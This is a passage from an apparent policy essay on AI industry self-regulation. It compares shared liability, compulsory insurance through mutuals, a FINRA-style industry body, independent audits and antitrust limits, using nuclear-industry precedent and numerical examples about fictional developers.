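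Shared liability also works when rivals would otherwise gain from an accident. If Alder's disaster brought Birch $1 billion of new business, Birch would still owe $6 billion, so it would want Alder to be careful whether or not hospitals could tell the two companies apart.

Gil Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, hiring outside auditors and sharing tools that detect or restrain dangerous behaviour in models. At present, a developer that builds such a tool can't easily profit from it, because competitors can copy it. If it also had to pay for their disasters, it would want them to use the tool.

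The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Gil Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the developer at fault has paid all it can. In the example, Alder still loses $40 billion, so it has as much reason to test as it did before.

That rule would bankrupt Alder, and Gil Friedman worries that a less scrupulous company could then buy its technology and hire its staff. Rivals could start paying earlier to keep Alder solvent, but that would weaken its motive to be careful. If they paid everything above $20 billion, the tests would be worth only $0.1 billion to Alder. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that Alder must repay. He also points out that this moral hazard already exists, since developers that can't pay for a disaster leave the cost to the public. Competitors are in a better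 position than the public to reduce that hazard.

The formula is a bigger weakness than moral hazard. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is, not how careful it is. If Elm doubled its testing, none of the three would change, and Elm would still owe $24 billion. To reward care, the formula would have to include something like audit results. The formula also gives the developers it rates riskiest the most reason to police the others. Elm has four times as much at stake in Alder's safety as Birch does, although Birch may know more about how to make a model safe.

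Shared liability could also lead developers to protect each other in court. As Gil Friedman acknowledges, it works only if courts hold developers responsible for disasters, but rivals that expect to share the bill will hope the court lets off the developer being sued. Nuclear companies did something similar to protect their reputation. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly out of court.

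### What reactor owners owe each other

American reactor owners already share liability under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, which could provide about $15 billion. With the private insurance and a possible 5% surcharge, the total is about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, Congress would decide whether to pay the victims more.

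The government has made sure it can collect the money. *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, a part of the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, requires each owner to show every year that it could pay, for example with a bank's letter of credit. If an owner fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf, place a claim on its property and suspend its licence. An owner pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full share would take more than six years. AI developers need no comparable licence, so a law that made them share liability would need another way to collect from a developer that refused to pay.

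No accident has yet cost enough for the owners to share the bill. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal fees, out of $140 million available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

Shared liability alone doesn't seem to have made the utilities police each other. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, but the utilities set up their safety institute and mutual insurer only after the 1979 accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that shared liability may not be enough when companies pay only after a disaster.

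Another likely reason is that each owner had very little at stake in any one rival's plant. Suppose every reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole $15 billion. Halving that risk at one reactor would save the owner of another about $7,900 a year on average, which wouldn't pay for an inspection. In the AI example, by contrast, Alder's tests would save Elm $120 million. The nuclear utilities' inaction is therefore weak evidence about what five AI developers would do.

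The nuclear scheme also charges a careful owner as much as a careless one, which Gil Friedman's formula is meant to avoid. Critics call the scheme's limit on liability a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American owners would have to pay at most $47.8 billion after a similar accident.

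In an AI scheme without a limit, one developer's accident could bankrupt several others. If Alder's unpaid damages came to $1 trillion, Birch would owe $100 billion and Elm $400 billion. With a limit, they would be more likely to survive, but the victims would bear any loss above the limit, and the developers would again have no reason to prevent that part of the loss.

### When insurers make companies more careful

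Insurance makes companies pay for accidents in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that governments should require frontier developers to buy insurance. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

Insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its accidents. But an insurer can also inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover them. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first $500 million of cover for each nuclear site, employs nuclear engineers and sets premiums partly by what they find at the plants. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that publishes crash ratings. However, some insurers have helped their customers hide information or carry out safety checks only for show.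 Liability insurance also didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, whose owner was already covered.

Trout finds that insurers do most to reduce risk when they specialise in one industry and have a few large customers, whom they can inspect cheaply. The possible losses should also be too large for the insurer to wait for accidents and then adjust its prices. Competition between insurers can discourage this work, because an insurer that makes a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper insurer. The most successful examples are nearly all mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers.

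Liability law matters too. If developers are liable only for negligence, an insurer can save money by helping them win in court. An insurer that covers the whole industry might even prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its peers. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

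A badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If thousands of AI companies each needed $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete on price and exclude disasters where they could. Google and Microsoft could buy the cover from their own subsidiaries, which would have no reason to improve anyone else's safety.

Trout would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to carry at least $2 billion each in insurance against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They couldn't buy it from their own subsidiaries. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6–10% of the insured amount, but he expects the market to fail well below $2 billion. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, it would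 make insurance companies set up a joint insurer, which would charge more.

A mutual insurer would give each developer a stake in its rivals' safety, because their accidents would use up money it had paid in. Members would also gain a real penalty for free riding, since a developer that lost its cover could no longer operate legally. The Frontier Model Forum lacks this power to exclude. Developers that shared residual liability might form a mutual voluntarily, to protect themselves from each other's bills. Gil Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms already insure each other in this way, although they compete.

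Trout thinks an insurance requirement might also raise developers' profits, because it could prevent an accident that turned the public against AI. In the earlier example of five developers, each was $0.22 billion better off if all five ran their tests than if none did, but none would run them voluntarily. A mutual that made all five test would raise their profits as long as it cost each of them less than $0.22 billion to run. But if an accident at one developer had earned each of the others $1 billion, making all five test would have lowered each developer's profits by $0.18 billion, before the mutual's costs. Trout's claim therefore depends on spillover being stronger than rival gain, which isn't yet clear for AI.

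The usual objection is that nobody knows how to price the risk of an AI catastrophe. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to judge how dangerous each company's technology is, as they have with cyberattacks, but replies that they can still require particular precautions, such as protection against malicious instructions hidden in text. They can also charge more to developers that operate on a larger scale or sell to riskier industries. Such pricing would do little to reward careful testing, but it might discourage reckless expansion.

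Another objection is that $2 billion is no longer a large amount for these companies. Anthropic could pay such a claim from the proceeds of its share sale, and a policy of that size would not cover the remaining liability from a much larger disaster. Even at 10% of the insured amount, the premium would be $200 million a year, roughly what Anthropic earned every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. A discount for good behaviour would therefore hardly affect its decisions, though inspections and the threat of losing cover might.

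### An industry body with the law behind it

FINRA, the brokers' organisation on which Hassabis modelled his proposal, shows how much legal backing can add to self-regulation. The law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can inspect its members and fine, suspend or expel them, and an expelled firm generally can't keep dealing with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the commission had a chance to review the decision.

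Such a body would let Birch report Alder to someone with the power to act. Unlike shared liability, it wouldn't give Birch a financial stake in Alder's safety, but it would supply the discipline that the optimistic argument requires, even if Birch would prefer Alder to have an accident. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would lack this legal backing.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers a body of this kind a reasonable idea but identifies several problems with copying FINRA, including funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the crisis destroyed much of the public's trust in those ratings. An AI body funded by developers' fees would face the same suspicion. FINRA tries to address this by having more public than industry representatives on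 its board, but the public representatives' interests can change over time.

Secrecy is another problem. Testers of a frontier model might find that it can help people build weapons, which is a kind of national security secret that FINRA's inspectors don't discover. A body with early access to every developer's models would attract spies. If it shared too little with the government, nobody might follow up a dangerous discovery. If it worked too closely with the intelligence agencies, it could lose its independence, and the public and foreign governments might not trust its conclusions.

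The body would also need a right to examine models. Developers now decide, release by release, what testers can see. Even with full access, testers have no settled way to measure a model's safety, and a certificate can become outdated when the developer changes the model.

The Council on Foreign Relations recommends separating the work of defining safety from testing for it. The people who decide what counts as safe would take no money from AI companies, which would instead pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. That would make it harder for a developer to buy a lenient standard.

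Mark's proposal for a supervised industry body would give developers more influence. Each would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Developers' safety staff could help write the audit rules, and industry money would let the body pay enough to hire experts. Mark answers the objection that companies would control the body by noting that they already lobby privately to influence policy. A formal body would at least make that influence public. This is a good reason to prefer such a body to the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that the rules would be strict.

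Keeping developers' money out of standard-setting is a more convincing safeguard, but it makes the body less self-regulatory. If outsiders write the rules, run the tests and impose the penalties, a shared reputation matters only because it might persuade developers to accept the arrangement.

### Helping customers tell developers apart

Spillover happens partly because customers can't see which developers are careful. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that independent audits can provide some of this missing information and push companies to improve their controls. An auditor can examine a developer's code and training methods without revealing them to competitors, then publish its conclusions. Customers can require a good result before buying, and investors can use the results to decide where to put their money.

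If hospitals believe the audit, it could decide whether Birch falls from 100 contracts to 85 after Alder's accident or rises to 120.

An audit can also make a precaution profitable for the developer that pays for it. In the earlier example, Alder skipped tests that cost $0.3 billion because they would have saved it only $0.2 billion. If a certificate that required the tests brought in more than $0.1 billion of extra profit, Alder would run them without pressure from its rivals.

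The drawback is that Birch, with its good audit, now stands to gain 20 contracts from Alder's accident and lose none, so it has no commercial reason to warn Alder of a fault or help pay for joint inspections. For most accidents this matters little, because Alder has a stronger motive of its own to be careful. But audits don't protect Birch if a disaster at Alder leads the government to restrict all AI agents, and they don't make Alder care about damage it could never pay for. Shared liability or compulsory insurance is more useful for those disasters, while audits work better for accidents that customers can notice and punish.

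Audits can also tie developers' reputations together. If a developer has a serious accident soon after passing an audit, hospitals may doubt every other developer that the same auditor approved. The danger is greater if developers pay the auditor and can choose a more lenient one. Trout argues that insurers are more credible, because they lose money when they vouch for an unsafe product. Several already insure AI products, but when he wrote in 2025 they covered only small and medium-sized accidents. An audit might also show that all the leading developers have the same weakness, in which case customers would be right to judge them together.

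### What antitrust law allows

Some of these arrangements require agreements between competitors, which can break antitrust law. But in September 2026, several current and former officials said that developers could already work together on safety in many ways. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the division, said that genuine safety work needed no exemption because the law didn't prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was more hostile, saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

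Woodward pointed to a 2014 government policy on sharing information about cyberattacks. It says companies are unlikely to get into antitrust trouble for exchanging technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it. Those details reveal little about prices, costs, customers or business plans. By the same reasoning, developers should usually be able to warn each other about jailbreaks, faulty test environments and other flaws. They can also test models together, as long as they don't use the arrangement to limit competition.

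Agreements on when to release models are much riskier. Suppose Alder and Birch agree to hold back their next agents for six weeks while they run more tests. Hospitals have to wait for a better product, and neither company has to worry that the other will release one first. Two companies that cared only about profit might sign the same agreement. The authorities would have to decide whether the delay made the agents safer and whether the companies could have achieved this without agreeing on a date. The analysis on Mondaq identifies similar difficulties with agreements on training budgets, the capabilities of models and technical standards.

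Each developer is free to slow down alone, but one that is racing wants its rivals to promise to slow down too. Clearly lawful cooperation therefore does little to solve the racing problem, although it helps developers learn from each other's mistakes.

A developer can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. Guidance would offer only partial protection, because private companies and state governments could still sue. Only Congress could grant a full exemption. Gil Friedman suggests writing one into the law that creates shared liability, and Trout expects compulsory insurance to protect joint safety rules in a similar way. A legal waiting period like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested would avoid much of the legal risk, because developers would be obeying a law instead of making an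 agreement with their competitors.
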